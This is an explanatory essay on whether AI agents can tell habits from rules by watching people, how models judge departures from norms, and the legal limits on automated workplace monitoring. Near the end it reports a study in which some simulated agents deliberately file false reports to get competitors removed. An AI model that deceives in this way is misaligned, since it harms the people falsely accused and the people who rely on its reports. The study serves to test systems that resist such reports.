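Before the warnings, perhaps 95% of people who thought signing in from abroad was wrong avoided it, compared with 50% of people who thought it was fine. Seeing someone avoid it would then multiply the odds that they disapproved by 1.9. If the warnings raise the 50% to 90% and leave the 95% unchanged, the same observation multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. A manager who reads a log made under enforcement, or an AI agent trained on it, can therefore learn a lot about what people do to avoid penalties but little about what they prefer or think is right. Exceptions are more informative, because someone who keeps signing in from abroad despite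 the warnings probably has a strong reason.

Monitoring is often meant to narrow behavior. Airlines analyze flight data to find landings that were too fast or too steep, and passengers benefit if pilots respond by flying more alike. An employer who reduces faked keystrokes also narrows behavior, and little of value is lost. A safety procedure hasn't failed just because it leaves less room for individual habits.

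This is a good defense of enforcing a standard that has its own justification. A safe landing speed depends on the aircraft and the runway, so it stays the same even if every pilot at an airline gets used to landing too fast. A baseline calculated from those pilots' landings would rise with their speeds and could eventually flag a pilot who slowed to a safe speed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related failure before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster at NASA, where engineers and managers gradually accepted damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had survived it.

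## Can an AI agent tell a habit from a rule by watching people?

Suppose Petra's employer wants an AI agent to take over part of her job and gives it a year of her logs to learn from. Before she approves an order above €5,000, she always gets a second signature, which company policy requires, and saves a copy of the order to her desktop, which is just her habit. Both steps appear in the log every time. Nobody will mind if the agent leaves out the copy, but leaving out the signature would break a rule meant to prevent fraud.

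### Three ways to learn from behavior

| Method | What the agent learns | What it assumes about Petra | What it might do with her two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Which action she usually takes in each situation | What she does is worth copying | Keep both |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The goals that best explain her choices | Her choices serve her goals | Drop both, if neither helps to get the order approved |
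| Norm inference | The rules her group enforces | She pursues her goals within limits that others share | Keep the signature, if it finds evidence that others require it |

Imitation is the simplest method, because the agent only has to predict what Petra would do next and then do it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers her goals from her choices. If she keeps choosing cheaper suppliers that deliver late, the agent infers that she cares more about price than speed. A step that serves no visible goal then looks like a mistake or an odd preference. Norm inference means working out a group's rules from how its members behave and how they react to behavior.

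*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example of how looking for goals can mislead a hypothetical AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. They also make far more arrows than they need. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. A system that looked for the purpose of each step might leave most of this out, since an arrow doesn't need to be warm to fly well.

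But the Awá treat these practices as rules. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly colored feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the mockery better evidence of a rule than the pointlessness of the practices.

### Recording staff to train agents

In April 2026, Meta told employees that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Meta argued that agents for everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026), and said it would not use the data for anything else. It wanted to teach the models basic skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

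Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the program. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In early June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month, it suspended the program because employees across the company could see sensitive data the program had collected (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*; Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Meta says participation would be optional if the program returned. By mid-September, it had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

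The difference between habits and rules hardly matters when a model is learning to use a dropdown menu. It matters more for what people check before sending a file and whom they ask first, which recordings of people at work also show. An agent trained by imitation would learn all of this together. The recordings may also be missing moments when many office rules apply, because employees would presumably pause them while handling confidential material.

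### Why frequency is weak evidence

Suppose an agent watches many people in an office to find out whether a step they usually take is a rule. Suppose also that 98% of people take the step if it's a rule and 95% if it's only a habit, and that others object to 70% of departures if it's a rule and 2% if it's a habit. The agent can use these rates to calculate how much each observation should change the odds that there is a rule.

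| What the agent sees | Probability under a rule | Probability under a habit | Effect on the odds of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person takes the step | 98% | 95% | × 1.03 |
| Twenty people all take it | 67% | 36% | × 1.9 |
| One person skips it and nobody objects | 0.6% | 4.9% | × 0.12 |
| One person skips it and somebody objects | 1.4% | 0.1% | × 14 |

Seeing twenty people conform is only weak evidence of a rule, because they would probably have done the same out of habit. If the agent started with even odds, it should think a rule is about twice as likely as a habit. If it then sees one departure that nobody objects to, the odds of a rule fall to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of 19%. The agent would need to see about 68 more people conform to cancel out that departure.

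Reactions are therefore much better evidence than frequency, but an agent may have to wait for them. If 5% of people skip the step, the agent will watch 20 people on average to see one departure, and it must also see how others respond. A departure alone multiplies the odds that the step is a rule by 0.4, compared with 0.12 if the agent also sees that others ignore it. Silence is also weak evidence in an office where people rarely object to anything. If they ignored 90% of breaches, an ignored departure would multiply the odds by 0.37.

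An act that draws no reaction can also be ambiguous. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a child on a first visit to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells seems to be allowed, but the child can't tell whether it's optional or required.

Olson and Forbus built a system that can represent this uncertainty by assigning evidence to "obligatory or optional" as a whole, without dividing it between the two. The system also stores how common a behavior is separately from whether it is required or forbidden, so it can record that cheating is both common and forbidden. It learns from sentences, not from watching people. The sentence "People never eat on the bus" changes only its record of how common eating on the bus is, while "You should not eat on the bus" changes its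 record of whether eating there is allowed.

### Inferring rules from costly behavior

Frequency is much stronger evidence of a rule when the behavior is inconvenient. Suppose getting a second signature takes an hour, and only 30% of people would bother if they didn't have to. Each person who gets one then multiplies the odds that a rule exists by about 3.3, and three such people multiply them by about 37.

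Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, used this idea in a simulation. Agents gather apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents follow rules such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory" or "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted". A newcomer has a list of 68 possible rules and starts by giving each a low probability.

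For each possible rule, the newcomer works out how attractive every action would be to an agent that followed the rule. It assumes that

P(action | rule) ∝ exp(*Q*)

where *Q* is the reward the agent can expect after taking the action, less any cost it attaches to breaking the rule. The newcomer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of each rule by how much better the observed action fits with the rule than without it. An agent that walks past a ripe apple in a neighbor's territory is giving up a reward, which is hard to explain unless something forbids taking it. This method is called Bayesian rule induction.

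Three experienced agents followed five of the 68 rules while the newcomer watched for 300 steps. On average, the newcomer became at least 95% confident in 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found 25% of the real rules, and 47% of the rules it had accepted were real. Watching longer helped it find more real rules, but the number of false ones it accepted grew faster.

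Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at a slightly different level of pollution. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. Similarly, no job in Petra's department has ever required anyone to open 500 contracts in a day, so an agent watching the department could conclude that nobody may do so.

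The newcomer also missed a real rule. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. The newcomer's average confidence in this rule reached only 0.4, because it couldn't tell whether the duty was hard to fulfill or didn't exist.

The experiment contained no sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions would provide evidence that a rule exists as well as a reason to obey it. Agents can also eliminate false rules by trying them out. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024), simulated medical agents tested possible rules in practice. They learned two real clinical protocols from a list that also held 30 other rules, without becoming confident in any false ones. The model also learned doctors' usual tendencies by a separate method, so it didn't have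 to treat them as rules. But this kind of test suits rules with a practical purpose, and the Awá rule about dark feathers would fail it because the rule doesn't make better arrows.

### What pointless rules reveal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules "silly rules" because following them gives nobody else a direct material benefit. They argue that these rules help a group by letting its members see how willing others are to punish breaches.

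In the model, everyone knows the rules but not how many members punish people who break them. When an important rule applies, a member gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers. Silly rules give members more chances to learn how many punishers there are. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for each interaction where an important rule applies, and risks a loss only in that interaction.

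The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 agents. When 60% of members were punishers but everyone had become unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly lasted 250 time steps. Groups with fewer silly rules were more likely to break up. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they could now expect to lose by staying. Both advantages depended on the enforcement of silly rules putting little burden on members.

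An AI agent could benefit in the same way. Before it can interpret an ignored departure, it needs to know how often people ignore breaches in general, and petty rules about clothing or greetings provide many low-stakes examples. But everyone in the model already knows the rules, so the model doesn't show that an observer could discover them this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. If an agent can't comply with all of them, it should compromise on the dress code before the speed limit.

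### The debate experiment

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find a group's rule and ignore its members' quirks. Two established agents, both running the model GPT-5 nano, discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer running the small model Gemma 3 4B joined them without knowing the rule they followed. When the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it find the right answer. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

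The researchers chose 48 arbitrary rules so that the models couldn't already know them from training. One rule was to include a star emoji, another was to write exactly three paragraphs, and others used invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer only watched at first, then took part more and more often over 50 questions.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. This test may be harsh because the newcomer's instructions didn't mention a possible rule. They were to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others wouldn't engage, and few people would think to do that by writing "drendal".

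Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message to fit the group's rule. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the established agents' conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that got no answer |
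| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each established agent thinks the rule is and whether it is enforcing it |

The modules helped a lot, but the results were uneven. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time on average, although it has no step for working out what the rule is. Rules that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while rules that required an exact count averaged 17%. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time under an otherwise identical rule. Some of these failures may have come from applying a rule rather than inferring it, since a model can correctly infer that a word must appear exactly twice and still miscount.

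### Copying the quirks too

The researchers next gave individual established agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol or word. The newcomer could in principle have learned that these were optional by noticing that it still got answers without them. Instead it over-imitated, copying unenforced habits along with the behavior that the rule required.

The modules that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the rule, which was to include a lightning bolt, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the Contrastive module missed the real rule, which was to include a star, and described a quirk instead. These two modules, which give more weight to sanctions, still over-imitated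 somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they assume the actions are norms, but they copy less when they lose something by it. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the modules about the limit. They also gave the established agents habits that took many more words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these would have little room left for an answer.

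Accuracy and rule-following both dropped steeply for nearly all the models and modules. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, lost more than half of its performance on both measures. A tight limit could make the task harder even for a newcomer that ignored the quirks. But the drop was largest for the combinations of model and module that had copied the most quirks before, which suggests they kept copying even when it hurt their performance.

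The experiment has several limits. The newcomer was a small model, though its size can't fully explain the results, because larger models ran the modules and the quirks also appeared in the modules' written descriptions of the rule. All the rules concerned the wording or layout of text, and all the questions came from one test, MMLU-Pro. The group was also very small and always obeyed the rule, so the newcomer never saw anyone else break it and could learn only from the sanctions it received.

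### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger models were better at following the rules in this experiment. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule about 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano. But the models that followed the rules more often also copied more quirks, so this doesn't show that stronger models are better at telling rules from quirks.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models in November, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café and had to complete a task like ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden rule might determine which door to use or what shape the queue should take. Whenever an agent broke the rule, a red X appeared on it. At least one other agent broke the rule while the newcomer was learning.

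After 200 steps, the researchers tested the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route would break the rule. The best model completed the task without a violation 55.3% of the time. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The models could sometimes correct themselves after a sanction for their own behavior, but they made poor use of other agents' behavior and the sanctions those agents received. This was some of the best evidence available, since seeing one person sanctioned can be more informative than seeing dozens comply. Extra training to predict what was permissible for themselves and others helped somewhat, but barely improved their ability to learn from others. An agent that learns mainly from its own sanctions has to break a rule to discover it. Breaking a rule in the simulated café results in a red X, but in Petra's job it could mean approving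 a fraudulent order.

Both experiments used arbitrary rules so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Many real office rules are familiar, and a model may recognize them without seeing any sanctions. The results are therefore most relevant to local rules that an outsider couldn't guess, and they probably understate how well an agent would do with familiar ones.

### Learning from one person's logs

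An agent that has only Petra's logs has less evidence than the newcomers in either experiment, because the logs cover only one person and don't show how anyone reacts to her.

Repetition by one consistent person adds almost no evidence, as with the woman in sunglasses whom Noah kept seeing. Twenty signatures from Petra multiply the odds of a rule by only about 1.03, and her desktop copies provide the same evidence. The agent's conclusion about either step will therefore depend almost entirely on what it assumed before it saw the log. A language model may well guess correctly that companies require second signatures and don't care about desktop copies. It would have more trouble with a rule peculiar to her company, such as never placing orders with a certain supplier in December. If Petra follows that rule, the log contains no December orders with that supplier.

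More data could help, but the most useful data is also the most intrusive. The data that Meta employees could see across the company included private conversations. A chat in which a manager tells someone off for skipping a signature would be much better evidence of a rule than a year of mouse clicks, but few employees would want their employer to train an AI agent on such chats.

An agent that can't tell a habit from a rule can still compare the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unnecessary step wastes €2 and breaking a rule costs €500. Keeping the step is then cheaper on average if the chance that a rule requires it is more than about 0.4%. By this reasoning, an agent doing Petra's job should copy both steps, and over-imitation is a sensible precaution.

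The argument fails when following the habit interferes with the work. Petra usually opens 40 files a day, and an agent that treated this as a limit couldn't prepare for an audit that required opening 500. It also fails when the copied steps add up, as they did for the newcomers that used up their 200 words.

Asking people would often be easier than watching them. Someone could ask Petra which of her steps are required, and she could probably answer in a minute. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies norms in groups of AI agents, argues that different social processes can produce similar behavior, so researchers need to make the agents' expectations observable.

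Imitating habits becomes riskier if the employer also uses the agent to check other people's work. The desktop copies do no harm as long as only the agent makes them. But if the agent reports a colleague for not making one, it has turned Petra's habit into a requirement for someone who never shared that habit.

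## Do AI models judge departures from the norm more harshly than people do?

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people report more violations when they answer questions about facts than when they judge whether something breaks a rule, and that models trained on the factual answers flag too many violations. This is a reason to expect monitoring software to be too strict when it decides whether someone has broken a rule. Research on newer language models is mixed. Some models rate bad behavior as worse than people do, and others don't. Several studies also found a different error, in which models expect people to behave better than they do.

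### Labels about facts and labels about rules

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four simple codes, each prohibiting three features. The school meal policy, for instance, prohibited meals high in sugar. Some participants never saw the code and only said which of the three features a picture or comment had. If they chose any, the researchers counted a violation. Other participants read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labeled each item.

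The two methods should give the same result, because an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of the features. But in all four settings, more items counted as violations when the factual questions were used.

| Setting | Code | Extra violations from the factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Office or school dress code | Under 8 percentage points |
| Comments | Rules of an online forum | Under 8 percentage points |
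| Meals | School meal policy | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| Pets | Apartment building's rules on dogs | 15 to 20 percentage points |

The two groups disagreed most about borderline meals, whose features were in dispute. Their labels differed significantly for 63% of these meals, compared with 38% of all the meals.

The gap remained when the researchers told the factual group about the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm someone. If a person thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, they should report one only when they are more than two-thirds sure. They might say yes to a factual question when they are only 50% sure.

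Counting everyone who sees at least one of the three features also magnifies small differences. Suppose 10% of people see each feature when they answer factual questions and 6% do when they judge violations. If their answers about the three features are independent, 27% of the first group and 17% of the second will see at least one.

A model trained on the factual labels learns the lower standard of proof. If those labels count 40 of 100 dogs as violations and people who judge whether the rule was broken count only 25, a model that reproduces the factual labels perfectly will flag at least 15 dogs that people would have allowed. In the experiments, models trained this way had higher false alarm rates in every setting. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

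This finding matters for monitoring people because monitoring software often works the same way. A log records that Petra signed in from abroad, and an administrator's rule counts that as a violation. Someone who judged her Sunday session after reading the company's policy might well let it pass. But the experiment used invented rules and online workers, and its factual labels recorded what was in a picture, not whether it was common. It therefore doesn't show that people or models condemn things for being unusual.

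### How severe are language models?

The models in that experiment were small classifiers that learned only from the labels. Language models learn from much more varied text, and their severity can depend on a single word. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked people and GPT-4o, now an old model, to rate from 0 to 5 whether sentences expressed an obligation. For everyday sentences with a word like "must" or "should", GPT-4o averaged 4.9 and people averaged 3.3. Without such a word, GPT-4o averaged 0.1 and people averaged 1.9. GPT-4o was therefore stricter than people when the word was present and more lenient when it was absent. An agent like this could treat advice in a staff handbook as a duty and miss a real duty stated without such a word.

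*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with 871 people on 450 everyday scenarios, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. Only the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rated the behavior as more wrong than people did. The ratings from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similar to people's, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the behavior as less wrong.

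The models did tend to expect more punishment. People thought the response would depend on how well the observer knew the offender:

| Observer | People expected no action | People expected a confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models overestimated gossip and verbal confrontation, although several did predict that strangers would intervene less. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip toward confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

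The models also made different kinds of mistakes. When Llama 4 Scout predicted a negative reaction from strangers, it was right 69% of the time, and it missed 4% of the negative reactions people expected. Claude was right 80% of the time but missed 27%. An employer would therefore get more false alarms with Llama and more missed cases with Claude.

The survey recorded what people expected, not what anyone did. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms, so the models may be even further from actual behavior than from the survey answers. The study also covered only American norms.

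These findings matter if an employer lets a model recommend how to respond to an alert, since a model that tends to recommend confrontation could lead the employer to presume wrongdoing when the alert is only a clue. They are weaker evidence about whom a model would flag, because Rai and colleagues took their scenarios from a collection of behavior already labeled as bad and didn't test harmless departures like Petra's.

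*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the answer format affects models' moral verdicts, and by different amounts in different models, so it can also affect comparisons of severity. In one case, part of this bias halved over seven weeks although the model's recorded name hadn't changed. An employer therefore can't assume that an earlier test of a model's severity still holds.

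### What is likely and what should happen

If models treated what is common as right, they would recommend whatever usually happens. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds. They compared six models' answers about who was *likely* to get the better outcome with their answers about who *should* get it.

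In one scenario, two candidates who differed only in race competed for an interview for a technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get the interview, citing evidence of discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both its prediction and its recommendation.

The researchers scored each model by taking how often it recommended treating the two people equally and subtracting how often it predicted equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, so both clearly separated predictions from recommendations. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or about zero when the scenarios didn't include the instruction to choose one person. It mostly predicted equal treatment, even where discrimination is well documented. This is nearly the opposite of assuming that what is common is right, because the model described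 the world as resembling what it recommended. The score also doesn't account for the fact that declining to predict discrimination can be reasonable caution.

The exact scores are sensitive to how the questions are posed. In a simplified version of the questions, removing "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by up to 0.46. When the models had to choose one of two identical candidates, all six favored whichever came first. The benchmark is about fairness between groups and does not test how models judge people who depart from a norm, so it is only indirectly relevant to monitoring.

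*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar gap between real and approved behavior. It compared how 120 pairs of models predicted human choices in games. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers people approve of.

| Setting | Comparisons the base model won | Comparisons the aligned model won |
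|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models did better when people's choices were closer to textbook solutions, and much worse once players had a history with each other and began to retaliate or build a reputation. Even in three of the multi-round games, aligned models won more comparisons in the first round, then lost most in later rounds.

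Shapira and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In theory, a common form of alignment training changes the probability of each answer so that

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the reward for the answer and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a player will retaliate and 40% that the player will cooperate. If cooperation earns one more unit of reward and *β* is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 7.4. The model now gives cooperation an 83% chance, although real players haven't changed.

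All 120 pairs of models were open-weight, and the experiments covered only games and lotteries. The results are still relevant to an employer who asks an aligned model whether an employee's behavior is normal. A model that overestimates how cooperative colleagues are could flag an ordinary office quarrel as suspicious, though none of the experiments tested this.

### The drift from average to ideal

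Earlier research found a similar tendency when models simply named a number. Bear and Knobe had found that people's idea of a normal amount lies between the average and the ideal. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with an invented hobby called "glubbing". The researchers gave it 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45, and a grade for each, with better grades sometimes going to more hours and sometimes to fewer. They then asked for the first number of hours that came to mind.

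GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was better and 36.5 hours when less was better. GPT-4 could still report the true average accurately, and its answers didn't shift significantly when the grades were random or absent. This is good evidence that the grades caused the shift, though it was much larger in one direction than in the other.

A second test, on real topics such as television and exercise, is less convincing. GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side of its own estimated average for 24 of 36 topics. But with randomness turned off, it answered about 3 to almost everything, and 4 when asked how many calories a person eats in a day. Most of the ideals were low, so a small number would often fall on the ideal side by chance.

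GPT-4's ideals were also stricter than people's. It gave zero as the ideal for 19 topics, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, GPT-4's ideal share of high-school students who drink underage was zero, compared with about 14% for people.

The same team extended the work in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). Their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports a drift toward the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. The drift was stronger in larger models and those with more training to follow instructions. In a medical example, GPT-4, acting as a doctor, tended to give recovery times shorter than its own average.

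More recent work suggests that part of the effect may come from models' difficulty with random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies this problem in models trained to follow instructions, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that it persists in Gemini 3 Pro. When asked to choose at random from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", models seemed to prefer "up". This difficulty could explain why an answer misses the average, but not why the glubbing answers moved in opposite directions when the grades were reversed.

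Newer models show a related tendency in surveys, though this evidence doesn't directly replicate the glubbing experiment. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with human survey data and found that alignment shifts their answers toward more benevolent values. Even when told to play a malicious person, the models never scored below the human baseline on helping others and avoiding harm.

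These results complicate the claim that models equate common with right. In these tests, a model's judgment of what is good affected its estimate of what is typical. That could make monitoring harsher in a different way. Suppose packers are idle for 30 minutes a shift, and an employer asks a model what is normal instead of measuring it. If the model's estimate is halfway between the true figure and an ideal of zero, the baseline will be 15 minutes, and a typical packer will exceed it every day. A baseline computed from logs would avoid this error.

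### Shared processing inside models

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how 14 open-weight models produce such judgments internally. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They copied the output of individual heads from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

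In each model, they identified ten heads that affected moral verdicts. The same heads affected judgments of manners, prudence, taste and reasoning about as much. On a separate set of ethical scenarios, removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable behavior, while removing ten random heads eliminated only 1% to 3%.

Much of this processing was also used for descriptive phrases, which don't concern anyone's conduct. The heads' share of the effect was about a fifth larger for judgments of conduct than for descriptive phrases about things. The difference disappeared when the phrase described something good or bad happening to a person and the prompt didn't contain the word "morally".

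But "descriptive" here refers to how good a thing or situation is, not how common it is, so the study doesn't show that models process "unusual" and "wrong" in the same way. It also doesn't show that models confuse theft with bad manners. When Liga and colleagues asked which kind of standard a phrase involved, the models' top choice matched the human label 81% to 92% of the time. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

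### When agents can report each other

Even a model that judges violations accurately may not report them honestly. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put agents in three simulated competitions: marketing products on social media, running chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Each agent knew the written norms and could report others for breaking them. Agents earned nothing after being removed.

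Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers had trained some of these on harmful advice or insecure code, both unrelated to the competitions, and had instructed others to win at all costs. The simplest system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports against their competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

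In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agents reported mostly real violations. Overfishing by others reduced their own catch, so they gained by reporting real offenders. A report's accuracy therefore depended partly on what the reporter stood to gain.

Ye and Steinhardt tried several methods of handling reports. The table gives each method's score when the bad agents were those trained on harmful material. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

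| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system removes the accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| A model checks it, and the system removes the reporter if the report is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

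Removing anyone who filed a false report did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation because good agents sometimes made honest mistakes. The system with growing penalties was the most reliable across all 12 combinations of competition and bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best system wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simplest system while catching the same share of bad agents.

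The system with growing penalties calculates a reporter's reputation as

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 0.67, just enough for one report to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 0.33, and it needs six accurate reports to recover. After two false reports it needs 18.

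These experiments suggest that employers should be wary of reports from an agent that benefits when someone else gets into trouble, as an agent might if its performance score depends on how many violations it finds. Otherwise, the experiments provide little evidence about how agents would judge employees. No people took part, the norms were explicit, and the worst reports came from agents with a motive to lie, not from agents that mistook a habit for a rule.

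The error rates wouldn't apply to a workplace either, because half of the simulated agents were bad and misconduct among employees is much rarer.

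## Which safeguards keep a deviation from counting as proof?

However accurate the software is, someone has to decide what actions an alert can justify. Laws can limit what an institution may record and compare, or how it may penalize someone who deviates. Some laws only let people find out how the system assessed them.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
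| GDPR ban on automated decisions (Article 22) | In force, with changes under negotiation | The penalty, when software alone decides |
| GDPR right to an explanation | In force | Secrecy |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by December 2, but most countries missed the deadline | Part of the baseline, the penalty and secrecy |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 | Secrecy, and how people supervise the system |
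| California's warehouse quota law | In force since 2022 | Secrecy and some penalties |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 | Secrecy, and the penalty when software replaces human judgment |

None of these laws generally requires proof that someone broke a rule. Article 22 would not prevent a manager from carefully reviewing Petra's Sunday session and still giving her a warning for "out-of-pattern access". Ordinary employment law may offer more protection. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), a British employer who dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe it happened, have reasonable grounds for that belief, and have carried out a reasonable investigation. In the US, most employers can dismiss people for almost any reason.

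### When does software make the decision?

The Amsterdam court applied Article 22's ban on purely automated decisions in the Uber drivers' case. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or explicitly agreed to by the person.

An institution might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this harder. SCHUFA gives people a score for how likely they are to repay a loan, and banks then decide whether to lend. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the banks give it a "determining role". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court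 based this on the German court's description of how heavily lenders relied on the scores.

This partly answers Metikoš's concern that an employer could add a reviewer who nearly always follows the algorithm. By the same reasoning, if an analyst confirms almost every alert, the software may legally be making the decision. But the Court didn't say how often a person must disagree with a score, and the case concerned a score that one company supplied to others.

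The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million, partly for breaching the ban, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR.

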